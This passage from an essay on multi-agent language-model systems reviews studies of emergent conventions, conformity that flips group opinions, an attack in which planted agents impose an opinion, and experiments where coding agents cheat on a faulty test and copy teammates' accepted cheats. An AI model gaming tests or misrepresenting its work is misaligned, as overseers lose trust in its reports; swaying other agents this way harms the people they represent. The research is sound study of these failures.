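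Every population self-organized to use a single letter. With three of the four models, this took no more than about 15 rounds. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed.

But some letters won far more often than others, even when single agents had shown no preference between them. When Llama 3.1 agents first chose between Q and M, 50.8% picked M, close enough to half to be chance. By the third meeting, at least 56.3% picked M, and its lead then grew.

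The bias came from how agents reacted to failure. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. An agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Testing agents individually before they interact would miss this bias.

Agents that never changed their letter could also overturn an established convention if there were enough of them. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter. In one case, agents abandoned the weaker letter without any outside pressure.

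Critics objected that the models might only be reproducing descriptions of similar games from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) cites the collective bias and the tipping points as evidence against this. I find the bias more convincing, because training on descriptions of the game wouldn't obviously make an agent treat Q and M differently.

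A group of agents that prefers M to Q harms nobody, but a quirk of the software might also determine which of two equally popular energy policies the group chooses, and no resident would have asked for that. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that interaction can strengthen a model's biases, create new ones or override its preferences, and that the outcome changes with group size in ways that differ between models. A trial with 24 agents could therefore miss the problem and be a poor guide to what 876 would do.

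### Agents that give up their opinions

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues came closer to testing values in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026). They gave nine language models 100 pairs of opposing opinions on subjects such as social justice and the environment. In the main example, 50 agents each started with one opinion from a pair. The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, told it what all the others supported and asked which opinion it supported.

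A single formula described nearly all the models and topics:

*P = ½(tanh[β(m + h)] + 1)*

*P* is the probability that an agent picks opinion A. *m* is the balance of opinion, which runs from −1 when all agents support B to 1 when all support A. *β* is the strength of conformity, and *h* is the model's own bias toward A. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1.

The formula predicts the following for two invented populations. Both have *β* = 2, lean toward A, and start with 90% of agents supporting B.

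| Leaning toward A (*h*) | Chance of picking A when the group is evenly split | Chance of picking A when 90% support B | Where the group ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 6% | Over 96% support B |
| 0.3 | 77% | 12% | About 99% support A |

A modest difference in the model's leaning reverses the outcome. When A has 10% support, agents in the first population pick it 6% of the time, so its support falls. Agents in the second pick it 12% of the time, so its support slowly grows until the whole group adopts it.

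The same thing happened in the simulations. When populations of Google's Gemma 3 27B model started evenly split between gender self-identification and biological sex classification, they settled on self-identification. When 45 of the 50 agents started in favor of biological sex classification, almost every run settled on that instead. But when the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the same model always settled on renewables, even when a large majority of agents started in favor of fossil fuels.

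De Marzo and colleagues call a population misaligned if it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even split. They estimate that this could happen for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma, about 60% with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. An attack could also cause it. Adding 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification was enough to make a population of 50 adopt that opinion and keep it after the 35 had gone.

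If the agents represented people, I would judge some of these results differently. A population in which 45 of 50 residents support an opinion should probably end up supporting it, although the result should still reflect the other five. It would be much worse if nearly all the residents supported fossil fuels and their agents persuaded each other to support renewables, because the municipality would have replaced its residents' opinions with those of the company that trained the model. De Marzo and colleagues would count that population as aligned because it followed the model's own leaning.

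No agent in these simulations represented anyone, and agents didn't remember their earlier answers. An agent with written instructions from a resident would have more reason to hold its position. The numerical agents of Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues have no opinions of their own about energy, which is an advantage of using a formula instead of a language model.

### Do agents keep to their instructions?

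An agent that represents someone also has to follow that person's instructions when other agents break theirs. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so no correct program could pass all the tests. Their instructions were not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code designed to pass the faulty test.

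Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of their teammates' code. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The teams had a common record, and an automatic check had approved the cheat. Both are centralized features, so this result doesn't show that decentralized groups are prone to cheating. Merely telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests had a large effect. Of the agents who were told this and worked alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who weren't told this and worked in teams whose record was still empty.

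Better central checking helped but did not stop the cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats in the record cheated anyway.

A separate experiment tested how cheating spreads through networks without central approval. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors, and planted one agent that always cheated. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating spread somewhat further in networks with random links (34%) than in tightly clustered ones (26%), but the experiment was too small to establish that difference.

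Agents could also discourage their neighbors from cheating. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when honest agents stayed silent. In the smaller teams, warnings worked much less well if the record had marked the cheat as accepted: 82% of agents cheated after a warning, compared with 20% if the record hadn't labeled the cheat.

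The choice of model also mattered. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it, so cheating doesn't always spread.

Vaid's experiments test whether agents keep to a rule about one value, honesty about the work, not how they combine different people's values. Something similar could still happen in a negotiation. If one agent exaggerated the weight its resident puts on safety, as Friend 1 did to get the private car, and the others saw it succeed, they might start exaggerating too.

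### Predictions about architecture and values

Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) survey more than 200 publications in *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* and argue that agents can acquire values from how they are organized. They suggest that a decentralized structure may embody resistance to monopolies of power and make the system less fragile.

The experiments only partly support this. Removing the center eliminates one way to monopolize power, but in one of Ashery and colleagues' populations, 2% of the agents could impose their choice on everyone else. Although a network can survive the loss of any single agent, one cheater can influence agents far beyond its neighbors. Whether the group resists such influence seems to depend at least as much on which model the agents use as on how they are connected.

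To protect privacy, *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* (Pesare, Hose and colleagues, 2026) recommends a hub that receives only the minimum it needs from each agent, such as an income range instead of an exact income. For pluralism, it recommends that agents deliberate with each other without a coordinator. In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of a climate summit. One agent emphasizes energy independence, another climate action, and a third the concerns of developing countries. Every agent talks to every other, and the system measures how far apart their positions are. If the agents stop making progress, the system nudges them toward compromise. If they still disagree, the user sees all the positions and decides.

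Fully connected groups haven't protected minority opinions well. They often got stuck on the wrong suspect in the murder mystery, and De Marzo and colleagues' agents gave up their opinions when they could see everyone else's. Giving each agent a distinct viewpoint might prevent this, and reporting disagreement is better than hiding it. But Pesare and colleagues present a design with examples and no experiments, and say researchers still need ways to measure whether a system preserves values.

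The design also relies on its builder to choose the three viewpoints, decide how to measure agreement and write the nudges. A central program could instead show the user three summaries side by side, which would keep every viewpoint intact. Deliberation is worth adding only if the agents correct each other's factual errors without losing their different viewpoints.
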